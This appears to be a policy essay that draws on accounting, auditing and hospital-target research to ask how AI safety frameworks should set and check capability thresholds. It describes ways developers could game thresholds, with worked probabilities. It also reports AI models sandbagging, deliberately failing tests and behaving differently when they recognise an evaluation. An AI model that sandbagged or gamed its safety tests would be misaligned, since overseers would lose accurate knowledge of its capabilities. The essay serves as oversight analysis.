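A checklist helps auditors collect signals but leaves them to work out what the signals mean together. *Reliance on Decision Aids* (Eining et al., 1997) compared auditors who had no aid, a checklist, or one of two tools that did more to interpret the signals together. One tool was a statistical model that suggested a risk rating. The other was an expert system, a program built to imitate specialists' reasoning. Its designers wanted it to engage auditors so that they would rely on it more.

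Auditors with the statistical model were better at distinguishing levels of fraud risk than those with a checklist or no aid. Those with the expert system did best and also chose more consistent responses. This fits Dawes's view that people are better at choosing and scoring indicators than at combining them. Wood likewise suggests that the checklist could calculate an initial rating from the auditor's answers, or a more experienced manager could make the rating after a junior auditor fills in the checklist.

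A decision aid is of little use if people ignore it. Hayes describes a 1986 experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own abilities made them less willing to follow a simple rule. In a later experiment, auditors facing penalties were generally reluctant to rely on a decision aid. In Hayes's own experiment, 132 senior auditors relied more on an aid when they considered it useful.

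Studying the signals more closely may not help either. In a 1997 experiment by Zimbelman, which Hayes also describes, some auditors had to assess fraud risk separately from other risks. They spent longer reading the red flags, but they planned extra hours of work for the honest company as well as the fraudulent one.

Most of these experiments tested auditors working alone, but AI developers usually decide in groups. *The Impact Of Groups And Decision Aid Reliance On Fraud Risk Assessment* (2010) reports that groups with a list of fraud risk factors made better decisions, even though they relied on the list less. Discussion may help people use a checklist as a prompt without letting it limit what they consider.

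Detecting fraud is closer to the AI developers' problem than hospital medicine is, because fraud is rare. Loebbecke and colleagues surveyed audit partners in 1989 and concluded that auditors meet too few frauds to learn much from experience. Rarity also makes statistical models look better in research than they would in practice. *Empirical investigation of the relevance and predictive ability of the SAS 99* describes a model, built from the standard's risk factors, that correctly classified 72% of fraudulent companies. The research used a matched sample, in which fraudulent companies were far more common than they are in practice. If one company in 100 were fraudulent and the model were also right about 72% of honest companies, then among 10,000 companies it would flag 72 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 2,772 honest ones. Only about one flagged company in 40 would be fraudulent.

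### Warnings that a company may fail

Auditors include a going-concern warning in their report if they seriously doubt that a company can stay in business over roughly the next year. They consider conditions such as repeated losses, missed loan payments and the loss of a major customer, along with management's plans for dealing with them. As with fraud, they must judge these conditions as a whole.

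A warning that a client may fail can alarm its lenders and customers and so help cause the failure. The client may also resent the warning and hire another auditor. Auditors therefore face a pressure like the one Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

Despite this pressure, auditors do not always favour their most valuable clients. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) reports that among companies that might have been in financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a going-concern warning. The proposed explanation is that auditors want to protect their reputations, presumably because wrongly clearing a large company attracts more attention. The developer of a famous AI model may have just as strong a reputational reason for caution, but it would give up much more than an audit fee if it found its own model too dangerous to sell.

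Formulas are not an easy alternative. The best known is Altman's bankruptcy model from the 1960s, which combines several financial ratios into one score. *Empirical investigation of the relevance and predictive ability of the SAS 99* cites a 2003 finding by Kuruppu and colleagues that the model was only 40% to 50% accurate on matched samples. If half the companies in a sample failed, random guessing would do about as well. The finding shows that a formula fitted to real outcomes can lose its value when people apply it to other companies, much as hospital scores do worse in new hospitals, but it doesn't show that auditors do better.

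### The lease tests at 75% and 90%

Accounting also offers a clear example of people designing their behaviour around a bright line. American rules used to divide leases into capital leases and operating leases. A company had to record a capital lease much as if it had bought the asset with borrowed money, with both the asset and the debt on its balance sheet. It disclosed an operating lease only in the notes to its accounts, so it appeared to have less debt.

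Under the old standard, a lease was a capital lease if it ran for at least 75% of the asset's expected economic life, or if the present value of the payments was at least 90% of the asset's value. Suppose a company leased a $1 million machine that should last ten years. A lease of seven years and five months would fall just short of the first threshold, which is seven and a half years. Payments with a present value of $899,000 would fall just short of the second, which is $900,000. The company could therefore use the machine for nearly three-quarters of its life, and pay almost 90% of its value, without reporting the debt.

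Hunter, Rose and colleagues, in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, cite research by Imhoff and Thomas, who found that companies with many capital leases used significantly fewer of them after the standard took effect, and correspondingly more operating leases.

Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, studied such behaviour in accounting more generally. They asked 253 auditors at one large firm to describe occasions when they believed a client had tried to manage its earnings, and received descriptions of 515 attempts. The table shows how the results depended on whether the accounting standard was precise and whether the client had structured the transaction to comply with it.

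| | Client structured the transaction | Client did not structure it |
|---|---|---|
| Precise standard | Auditors were less likely to require a correction | Auditors were more likely to require a correction |
| Imprecise standard | Auditors described few attempts | Auditors described many attempts and were less likely to require a correction |

A precise rule helps whichever side can show that the rule supports it. *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* (Nelson, 2002) explains that auditors could firmly refuse a treatment that a specific rule forbade. If a client had structured the transaction to satisfy the rule, auditors were usually reluctant to argue that it broke the spirit of the standard, even when the standard warned that its criteria did not apply in all circumstances. Under an imprecise standard, clients had less reason to restructure a transaction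 because the auditor might still reject it, so they tried instead to argue for the interpretation they preferred.

The survey relies on the recollections of auditors at a single firm and covers only the attempts they noticed. The auditors were more likely to require corrections from small clients than from large ones, so the survey's findings about large clients are less reassuring than those of the research on going-concern warnings.

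In 2016 the American and international accounting standard-setters both replaced their lease rules. Christensen (2023), in *An Evaluation of the Informativeness of the Dual-Classification System for Leases*, notes that the international board abolished the two lease classes for companies that lease assets, while the American board kept them. Under both sets of rules, however, companies now put most leases on the balance sheet, so keeping a lease just below a classification threshold gains them much less than it used to.

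The accounting boards dealt with the problem mainly by changing the consequence of the classification, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Anthropic relaxed the consequence, but the boards extended much of the strict treatment to leases that had been below the threshold. The AI equivalent of the boards' approach would be to require strong safeguards for every frontier model, so that developers would gain little from a finding that their model was just under a threshold. That would avoid many disputes over borderline models but cause more false alarms.

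### Do vague standards restrain people?

Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, asked financial executives to classify a lease under either a more or a less precise standard. Executives given the less precise standard were less likely to choose the aggressive treatment, which kept the debt off the balance sheet, and they agreed with one another more. A strong audit committee, the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts, made executives less aggressive under the more precise standard but had no effect under the less precise one.

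Agoglia and colleagues favour the explanation that executives worry about having to justify themselves. An executive can point out that the lease is on the permitted side of a bright line. If the standard has no such line, a regulator may challenge the executive's reading of it, so a cautious choice is safer.

Evidence from real companies is divided. Collins et al. (2012), in *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards*, compared large companies using the American lease standard with similar ones using the international standard, which had no bright lines, and their results agreed with the experiment. But *The standard-setters' toolkit*, which covers retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, reports that leaving out the bright-line tests did not materially increase the use of capital leases. Explicitly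 requiring companies to apply a principle made no material difference either. Executives may be more careful in an experiment than in a company that has arranged its leases the same way for years.

The effect also depends on what people are rewarded for. Hunter and colleagues gave a similar lease case to 135 people who prepare accounts, more than half of them chief financial officers. When incentives rewarded short-term results, the precise standard led to more aggressive choices, as in the earlier experiment, but when they rewarded long-term performance, it led to less aggressive ones. A finding about people under short-term pressure therefore may not apply to a company whose leaders expect to face the long-term consequences of a mistake.

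Hunter and colleagues describe an experiment by Peytcheva in which people decided whether a picture showed a duck or a rabbit and had a financial reason to answer "rabbit". Following rules or principles made no difference when the picture was fairly clear, but when it was ambiguous, people following principles were less likely than those following rules to answer "rabbit". This is mildly encouraging for expert judgment in the grey zone that Karnofsky described, although deciding whether a model could help build a weapon is very different from identifying an animal in a picture.

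*Principles-Based Standards and Earnings Attributes* (2016) reports that managers on average used the discretion that vaguer standards gave them to describe their transactions better. But some used it to manage earnings when their company was close to bankruptcy, growing fast, issuing shares or near a prominent earnings target. Rapid growth and the need to raise money are also common among AI developers.

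A stricter standard may not make decisions more cautious if people can still choose how to read the evidence. In a study by Cuccia and colleagues, described in Nelson's review, professional tax preparers who had to meet a more demanding standard interpreted the evidence more generously, and their decisions were just as aggressive as before. An AI developer with a strict capability threshold could similarly decide that a worrying test result was unrealistic.

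Replacing words with numbers does not reliably help either. Nelson cites research by Amer and colleagues in which audit managers gave very different numerical meanings to words such as "probable", which seems a good reason to state a percentage. But when auditors had to estimate risks, some studies found more agreement with numbers and others with words. A number is clearest when people can calculate the quantity they compare with it, such as the length of a lease or the compute used to train a model.

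Consultation can also give false reassurance. In another study that Nelson describes, auditors considered their choices more justifiable if they had consulted another partner, whether or not they had followed the partner's advice. A record that a developer consulted outside experts is therefore weak evidence that its decision was sound, unless the record also shows what the experts advised and how the developer responded.

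### When an interested party supplies the evidence

An AI developer, like an audited company, supplies most of the evidence about itself and benefits from a favourable verdict. Auditors can reduce this problem by asking a company's bank to confirm its balance or by watching staff count the stock. The closest equivalent in AI is for outsiders to run their own tests, as Irregular did with OpenAI's Astra. This works well for hacking ability, which outsiders can test directly, but less well for the pace of a company's research, because most of the evidence is in the company's own records.

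Nelson and colleagues' accounting research suggests that an outside evaluator would have the strongest case when a framework states a precise threshold and the developer has not tailored its model or tests to stay below it. If it has, the same precision would help the developer. A framework could protect the evaluator's position by treating a score below the threshold as only the first step in an assessment, as the SEC's staff did with the 5% rule, and by allowing other evidence to count against the model.

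Auditors also work under shared standards and outside checks that AI evaluators mostly lack. Companies in the same market follow the same accounting standards, whereas AI developers write their own capability thresholds. Auditors need a licence, which they can lose. Regulators inspect their work, and investors can sue them. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms, collapsed after the fraud at its client Enron.

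These differences limit how far the experiments on vague standards apply to AI developers. Agoglia and colleagues think executives were cautious because someone with authority might reject their reasoning, and Brattle's *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017) suggests that fear of lawsuits may also play a part. A developer that writes a vague threshold and then judges its own model has less reason for such caution. The experiments therefore offer little support for replacing bright-line triggers with expert judgment in a purely voluntary framework. They are more relevant in the European Union, where the Commission can now reject a developer's reasoning and fine the developer.

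## Which arrangement is easier to game?

Gaming a rule means obeying it while defeating its purpose, as when a company ends a lease just short of a limit. Both developers and models can game a safety framework, because a developer may want a reassuring result and a model may produce one by underperforming.

A developer can plan around a published bright-line trigger more easily than around a signal panel, because it knows exactly what it has to stay below. Panel results are easier to interpret favourably once they are in, at least if experts weigh them without a formula. Planning around a trigger often leaves records that an auditor could find, such as discarded test runs, while favourable interpretation leaves fewer records and the experts may not notice they are doing it.

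Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tended to break down when policymakers used them to control the economy. A high score on a biology quiz gives some warning that a model could help someone make a weapon, because answering the questions and giving that help both depend on knowledge of biology. If a developer finds a way to lower the score without removing the knowledge, the quiz no longer gives that warning.

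### Staying below the line

The simplest way for a developer to keep a model's score below a capability threshold is to test it less thoroughly. The developer can give the model few tools, stop improving the prompts early, or count refusals as wrong answers. Weak elicitation may be deliberate or may just result from a tight schedule. Outsiders will struggle to tell which, because test records don't show what else the testers could have tried. The best check is probably to have a separate team test the same model and see whether it scores higher.

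The effect of choosing among test runs is easier to calculate. In the earlier example of a 100-question test, a model with a true pass rate of 52% had a 31% chance of scoring below the cut-off of 50. If the developer runs three independent tests and reports the lowest score, the model will appear to be below the line unless all three scores reach 50:

chance of a miss = 1 − 0.69³ ≈ 67%

With ten runs, the chance is over 97%. The table compares some reporting rules, again for a safer model with a true pass rate of 40%.

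| Score the developer reports | Miss: the 52% model is below 50 | False alarm: the 40% model reaches 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A single run | 31% | 3% |
| Lowest of three | 67% | under 0.1% |
| Average of three | 23% | under 0.1% |
| Highest of three | 3% | 8% |

Averaging makes good use of the extra runs. Requiring the highest score is stricter, because another run can then only count against the developer. It also suits a threshold based on what a model can do at its best. These figures assume new questions for each run. If the developer repeats the same questions, scores vary less, so it gains less by choosing which score to report. These rules work only if somebody knows how many runs there were, so a framework could require testers to register each run before it starts.

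A developer can also stop just short of a line, for example by ending a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. If the line marks a real danger, stopping below it is what the rule is for. It becomes gaming if the developer then reaches the same capability by a route that the rule does not count. Researchers could see companies avoiding the old lease limits because there were many leases to examine. But each developer releases only a handful of frontier models a year, too few to reveal a suspicious cluster of scores just below a cut-off.

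### Honest and convenient revisions

A developer that can rewrite a threshold does not need to stay below the old one. Some rewriting is reasonable, because the first thresholds were partly guesses. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that OpenAI described its own thresholds as "speculative" in its 2023 framework. Calling thresholds provisional is honest about the uncertainty, but it makes it hard for a reviewer to establish whether the company has complied.

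A revision is suspect if the developer would not have made it had the latest model scored the other way. Outsiders can't observe this directly, but timing is good evidence. A change the developer announced before testing the model could not have depended on the result. If the change came later, the developer can report the result under both the old rule and the new one, as OpenAI did when it replaced its biology tests for Astra.

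It also matters whether the developer looks equally hard for errors that raise a score and errors that lower it. If a team checks for memorised or guessable questions only when a score is higher than it wanted, every correction may be justified, but nearly all of them will lower the score. The team would be more believable if it ran the same check after every test.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' frameworks. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This suggests, but does not prove, that developers revised commitments for their own convenience. If the first frameworks were deliberately cautious, developers would also relax more commitments than they tightened as they learned more.

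Developers' incomplete disclosure of the changes is harder to explain innocently. Zhu compared each revision with the developer's own account of it. Readers of those accounts could not properly identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if a general mention of the type of commitment counts as disclosure. On the stricter count, developers left 70% of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as substantially accelerating AI research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020 to 2024. It later dropped the number and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

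Zhu does not infer any intent to hide the changes, and suggests that the people who write the accounts may be more enthusiastic about what they have added. Language models did much of the coding, and no human checked it independently of Zhu. It was also hard to distinguish full from partial disclosures consistently, so the gap between 64% and 30% deserves more attention than either figure alone. A marked-up copy of the old text avoids most of these difficulties. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions in the study, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

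### Reading a panel selectively

Suppose a model has crossed a threshold, and each of ten independent indicators has a 60% chance of detecting this. All ten will be positive only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). A developer who wants a reassuring result will therefore have at least one to cite more than 99% of the time, and four on average.

The table shows how much the interpretation can matter when six indicators are positive and four are negative. As in the earlier examples, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold starts at 10%, each positive result triples the odds, and each negative result halves them.

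| What the reviewers do | Probability that the model has crossed |
|---|---|
| Count all ten results | 84% |
| Discard half the results of each kind | 43% |
| Discard half the positive results only | 16% |
| Count only the four negative results | 0.7% |

An outsider who has all ten results can easily expose a developer that reports only four. Discarding half the positive results is harder to challenge, because the reviewers may have a sensible reason in each case, such as a test that was too easy or a faulty question. The bias comes from their not looking for similar faults in the reassuring tests.

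This can happen without any wish to deceive. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that people tend to ask whether they can believe a welcome claim, but whether they must believe an unwelcome one. Experts under the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic would have reason to do the same.

A recent verdict shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a company has weighted its evidence well or conveniently. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model had reached the threshold for known biological and chemical weapons but not the one for novel weapons, explaining that it had not improved on several weaknesses the company had considered "disqualifying" in an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. This may well be right, since a model that can't do an essential part of a specialist's job can't replace the specialist. But a disqualifying weakness outweighs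 any number of impressive results, so the verdict can depend on which weaknesses the company decides to count. Anthropic deserves credit for applying the same ones to two models in a row. Naming them before testing would be better still, because it would then be hard to argue that a later model that overcame them was still below the threshold.

An outside reviewer can also end up relying on evidence the developer selected. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic about this and other models, including 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR added a few tests of its own. Having 212 scores makes it harder for a developer to hide a general trend, but it also helps anyone who wants to pick out a few that support a preferred conclusion.

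A formula fixed in advance prevents selective weighting, though a developer can still manipulate the inputs. For example, if three positives out of five indicators trigger stronger safeguards, the developer could make a positive less likely by running a test three times and reporting a positive only if all three runs are positive.

| What the developer reruns | Miss with one indicator | Miss with three out of five |
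|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 32% |
| One indicator | 78% | 45% |
| All five indicators | not applicable | 93% |

The panel performs much better than a single test when the developer manipulates one indicator, but worse when the developer manipulates all five, because combining the results reinforces their shared bias.

Publishing the formula lets people see which inputs to manipulate. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how American law schools gamed individual indicators in the *U.S. News* rankings, which added up several indicators using published weights and left no room for discretion. Some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

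### Neglected tasks and hidden weights

Economists have studied why people who are paid for one part of a job neglect the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics fear that teachers will drill basic skills and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and clear speech, which the tests do not measure.

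In the simplest version of the model, a teacher finds an hour of work equally hard whichever task it goes to. Moving an hour from an unmeasured task to a measured one therefore earns a bonus for no extra effort. Any bonus draws attention away from the unmeasured work, and a larger bonus draws away more. If teachers would do a reasonable amount of both kinds of work without a bonus, a fixed wage can be the best arrangement, even when the test scores are accurate. More generally, the harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured task should be.

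A safety team also has measured and unmeasured work. Its managers can easily see whether it has completed the listed tests by the release date, but not how well it has searched for dangers that nobody listed. If a framework ties every consequence to the listed tests, the team will probably search less. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests giving such tasks to different people. One team could run the scheduled tests, while another, whose pay and standing did not depend on the release date, searched for unlisted dangers.

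Another possible remedy is to keep people uncertain about what will count. Suppose an employee has ten hours to divide between tasks A and B, one of which they find slightly easier. The employer wants some of each but does not know which is easier. If every hour earns $2, the employee earns $20 however they divide the time, so they will spend all ten hours on the easier task.

Now suppose the employer will choose between two pay formulas by tossing a coin after the work is done. One pays $3 an hour for A and $1 for B, and the other pays the reverse. Ten hours on A will earn either $30 or $10, while five hours on each will earn a certain $20. An employee who dislikes risk will divide the time more evenly. Students who don't know the exam questions have a similar reason to study the whole syllabus.

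Ederer and colleagues show that hidden weights are not always better. Hidden weights expose the employee to more risk, and the employee has to be paid for bearing it. In their model, an open scheme is better if the employee has no private information about which task is easier, if the employee is not risk-averse enough to spread effort across the tasks, or if the employer has little need for balanced effort. Hidden weights do best when the employee is strongly risk-averse and only slightly prefers one task to the other, and the employer can measure both tasks accurately.

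AI developers meet some of these conditions. They know better than any regulator which tests their models will do well on. Balanced testing also matters, because danger could come from an area they have neglected. It is less clear whether they dislike risk enough, since a company that has fallen behind its rivals might prefer to take risks.

The larger difficulty is that under a voluntary framework, the developer's own experts weigh the evidence, so the weights are hidden from the public but known to the company that might game them. The model requires the developer to be uncertain about the weights, and only a regulator or an independent evaluator could maintain that uncertainty.

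Secret weights would also make public checking harder, because outsiders could not recalculate a verdict or tell whether two companies had faced the same standard. Bevan and Hood, whom Ederer and colleagues quote, proposed more randomness in the assessment of English hospitals and accepted that it would come "at the expense of transparency". The formal model includes the risk to the employee but not this loss of transparency. A regulator could reduce the loss by publishing the full list of possible tests beforehand and the weights afterwards, but it would then need to vary the weights each time.

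### When the model recognises the test

A developer's tests can also fail because the model behaves differently when it recognises them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that all twelve models they studied were much better than chance at telling tests from real use. In each of the three commercial families they compared, the newest model was the best at this. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

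Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study for OpenAI, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, whereas models trying to look safe would be expected to do better in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. A model's guess about a test's purpose may therefore matter more than its awareness of being tested.

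Other evidence is more worrying. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had worked out the right answers to a test and then deliberately failed it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took improper shortcuts in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told that the task measured its behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, developers can't assume that knowing about a test won't change a new model's behaviour just because it barely changed the last one's.

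Developers can partly measure evaluation awareness, but its effect on their verdicts is less clear. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts showed strong signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company said little about whether this made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Without that information, readers don't know which way to correct the results.

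Evaluation awareness can also inflate a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a public benchmark and obtained its answers. In a test of dangerous capability, an inflated score could cause a false alarm.

To game a signal panel, a model would have to underperform on many tests at once, but a model that recognises one test may well recognise the others. If ten independent indicators each detect a dangerous model 60% of the time, as before, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500. If there is also a 5% chance that the model recognises the tests and hides its ability in all of them, the chance of ten misses rises to about 5%, nearly 500 times as high.

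The possibility of sandbagging makes negative results much less reassuring. If each indicator is negative for 80% of models below the threshold, all ten will be negative for 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of them. Ten negative results are then only about twice as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one (11% against 5%), which is about as reassuring as a single negative result would be without the risk of sandbagging. The 5% is an invented figure, but even at 1% the ten results would be far less reassuring than they look.

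More indicators help only if some of them do not depend on the model choosing to perform well. Records of what users have achieved with the model are one example, although the model may behave differently with users too. Because a model can fake a failure but not a working cyberattack, one convincing success should arguably outweigh many failures, unless the model simply found the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls awareness of testing "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument", and this applies to both bright-line triggers and signal panels.

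The two arrangements may still differ when tests become unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. An inconclusive test leads to no response under a trigger that requires a high score, but it counts against a developer who has to make a rule-out case.

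### The four-hour target in English hospitals

A line can still be useful when people game it. Since 2004, English hospitals have had a target for how long patients spend in the emergency department. By 2011 they had to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of patients within four hours of arrival. Managers could lose their jobs if their hospitals kept missing the target. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed it in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating one.

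Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits between 2011 and 2013. The records show a large spike in departures just before four hours, as one would expect if staff were working to the limit. Falsified times explain little of the spike. If staff record times honestly, each final digit from 0 to 9 should be about equally common, and by this test fewer than 1% of records were likely to be wrong.

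The target did distort medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests, and a patient's chance of being admitted to a ward rose by 4.6 percentage points. The extra patients received no significant additional treatment there, so many of these admissions seem to have been made to meet the target. They raised the cost of patients' care over 30 days by about 5%.

Yet among the patients whose waits the target affected, deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. After a year the reduction was about 3%. These patients spent 21 minutes less in the department on average. Gruber and colleagues attribute the lives saved to faster treatment rather than the extra admissions. Sicker patients had larger cuts in waiting time and larger falls in mortality, but no larger rise in admissions. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but had much the same effect on deaths.

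Gruber and colleagues had no hospitals without the target to compare with, so they estimated what would have happened around the four-hour mark from the pattern among patients with much shorter or longer stays. This assumes that the patients whom staff hurried through were similar to those who stayed past four hours. The two groups were similar in age and in how often they came by ambulance, but the hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would probably make the estimated benefit too small. A separate English study of more than five million patients, reported in HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*, also supports the view that waiting itself is dangerous. It found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival.

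The hospital target helped patients because staff met it largely by treating people sooner. A cut-off on a dangerous-capability test is less promising because a developer can stay below it by testing less thoroughly, which protects nobody. Targets for what a developer must do are more like the hospital target. For example, if OpenAI's staff did only enough to meet the company's 30-minute target for monitoring alarms, the alarms would still arrive within half an hour.

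## Who answers for the decision when it rests on judgment?

An English hospital that missed the four-hour target paid a fine without anyone having to show that its doctors had used bad judgment. If a safety framework sets a bright line and the developer publishes its measurement, an outsider can compare the two. If the developer's experts weighed the evidence instead, an outsider can only dispute their judgment, and the developer can reply that reasonable people disagree.

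METR questioned Anthropic's verdict that AI had not yet doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that describing the speedup as roughly twofold would have told readers more. But METR had no clear basis for alleging a breach, because under Anthropic's policy, Anthropic itself determines whether a model has met the automated-research threshold.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

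Outsiders can also ask how a developer reached its judgment. Process accountability means the developer has to justify how it made a decision, while outcome accountability means it has to answer for the result. A developer that tests a model carelessly but releases it without incident has a bad process and a good outcome.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed experiments on accountability and found that having to justify a judgment does not reliably improve it. People think most self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience wants accuracy, cares more about how people reason than about a particular result, and has a legitimate reason to ask. People who can guess what the audience wants tend to move towards it.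 People who learn only after committing to a decision that they must explain it tend to look for arguments to defend it.

Holding people accountable only for outcomes often did harm in these studies. For example, it made them more likely to keep funding a failing project, presumably because stopping would have meant admitting failure.

The staff who write Anthropic's risk reports know from the start that they will have to explain their reasoning, which should improve it. But the chief executive helps decide whether a report is adequate, and the staff can probably guess which conclusion would be more convenient. Outside reviewers' views are harder to guess, but under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) the reviewers may receive a report up to a week after the board does, when the executives have already approved it. Anthropic hopes outside reviewers will eventually finish before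 the board's review.

Later experiments were less favourable to process accountability. In *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) had people make judgments from several cues. Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability when people could simply add the cues together, but not when the meaning of one cue depended on another. Signal panels often contain cues that depend on each other in this way. For instance, a low test score is reassuring on its own, but not if the transcript shows that the model recognised the test.

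In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy made better predictions than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. The latter group shared more useful knowledge with others. Accountability for both gave some of each benefit.

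The forecasters repeatedly found out whether they had been right, but AI developers rarely do for catastrophic risks. A record without catastrophes is weak evidence of good judgment, because a company whose decisions created a 2% chance of catastrophe each year would still have about a 90% chance of getting through five years without one (0.98⁵).

Developers could still answer for smaller predictions. Before a release, a safety team might estimate the chance that outsiders will find a universal jailbreak within three months. Such forecasts are commonly scored by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If someone does find a jailbreak, a team that gave it a 10% chance gets a penalty of 0.81, while one that gave it 40% gets 0.36. One forecast proves little, but the average penalty over several dozen would show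 whose judgment deserves more trust.

### Who decides inside the company

At Anthropic, internal experts draft each risk report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic set up the Trust to choose most of the company's directors, and the Trust has no financial stake in the company.

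The board and the Trust normally receive the decision without having to approve it. But both must approve a report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway. This exception is sensible because every company in a race can use that argument at once.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models, oversees compliance with the policy, interprets its wording and receives complaints that the company has broken it. An outside auditor would probably want to separate these roles. Staff can also complain anonymously to an executive who does not report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer must reach a board member. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

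At least 200 Anthropic employees see the unredacted risk reports. They are well placed to notice if the public version is misleading, although many presumably own shares in the company. Until July 2026, the policy required Anthropic to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, who now receive minimally redacted ones. Anthropic made the change to protect sensitive information as the company grew, but the change also reduced the number of people who could object.

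At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management decides, but the board can reverse a decision under the Preparedness Framework. The board's Safety and Security Committee gained a firmer role in October 2025, when Delaware's attorney general set conditions for accepting OpenAI's new corporate structure. The committee can require further safeguards or stop a release even if the company's risk thresholds would permit it. Its members can therefore use their judgment to overrule a reassuring test result, but not to relax safeguards after a worrying one.

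OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires the company to document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. Writing down these conditions makes the judgment easier to check later, because someone can see whether any of them has occurred. The framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing the list in full, so the people able to check may mainly be the company's directors and regulators.

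Under its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind sends the response plan for a model that has reached a critical level to corporate governance bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. An outsider can't tell which of these bodies has to approve the plan, or what happens if they disagree.

### What outside reviewers can see and publish

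Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review at any time and approves the reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff. They see almost everything, have 30 days to comment, and assess whether the company's redactions are reasonable.

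The first condition is hard to apply to Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 that its research as a whole, rather than any particular model, had met the threshold. The review rule refers to models, so Anthropic could argue that the declaration does not trigger it. The Responsible Scaling Officer would settle that question too.

Anthropic has allowed more review than its policy requires. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research took just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

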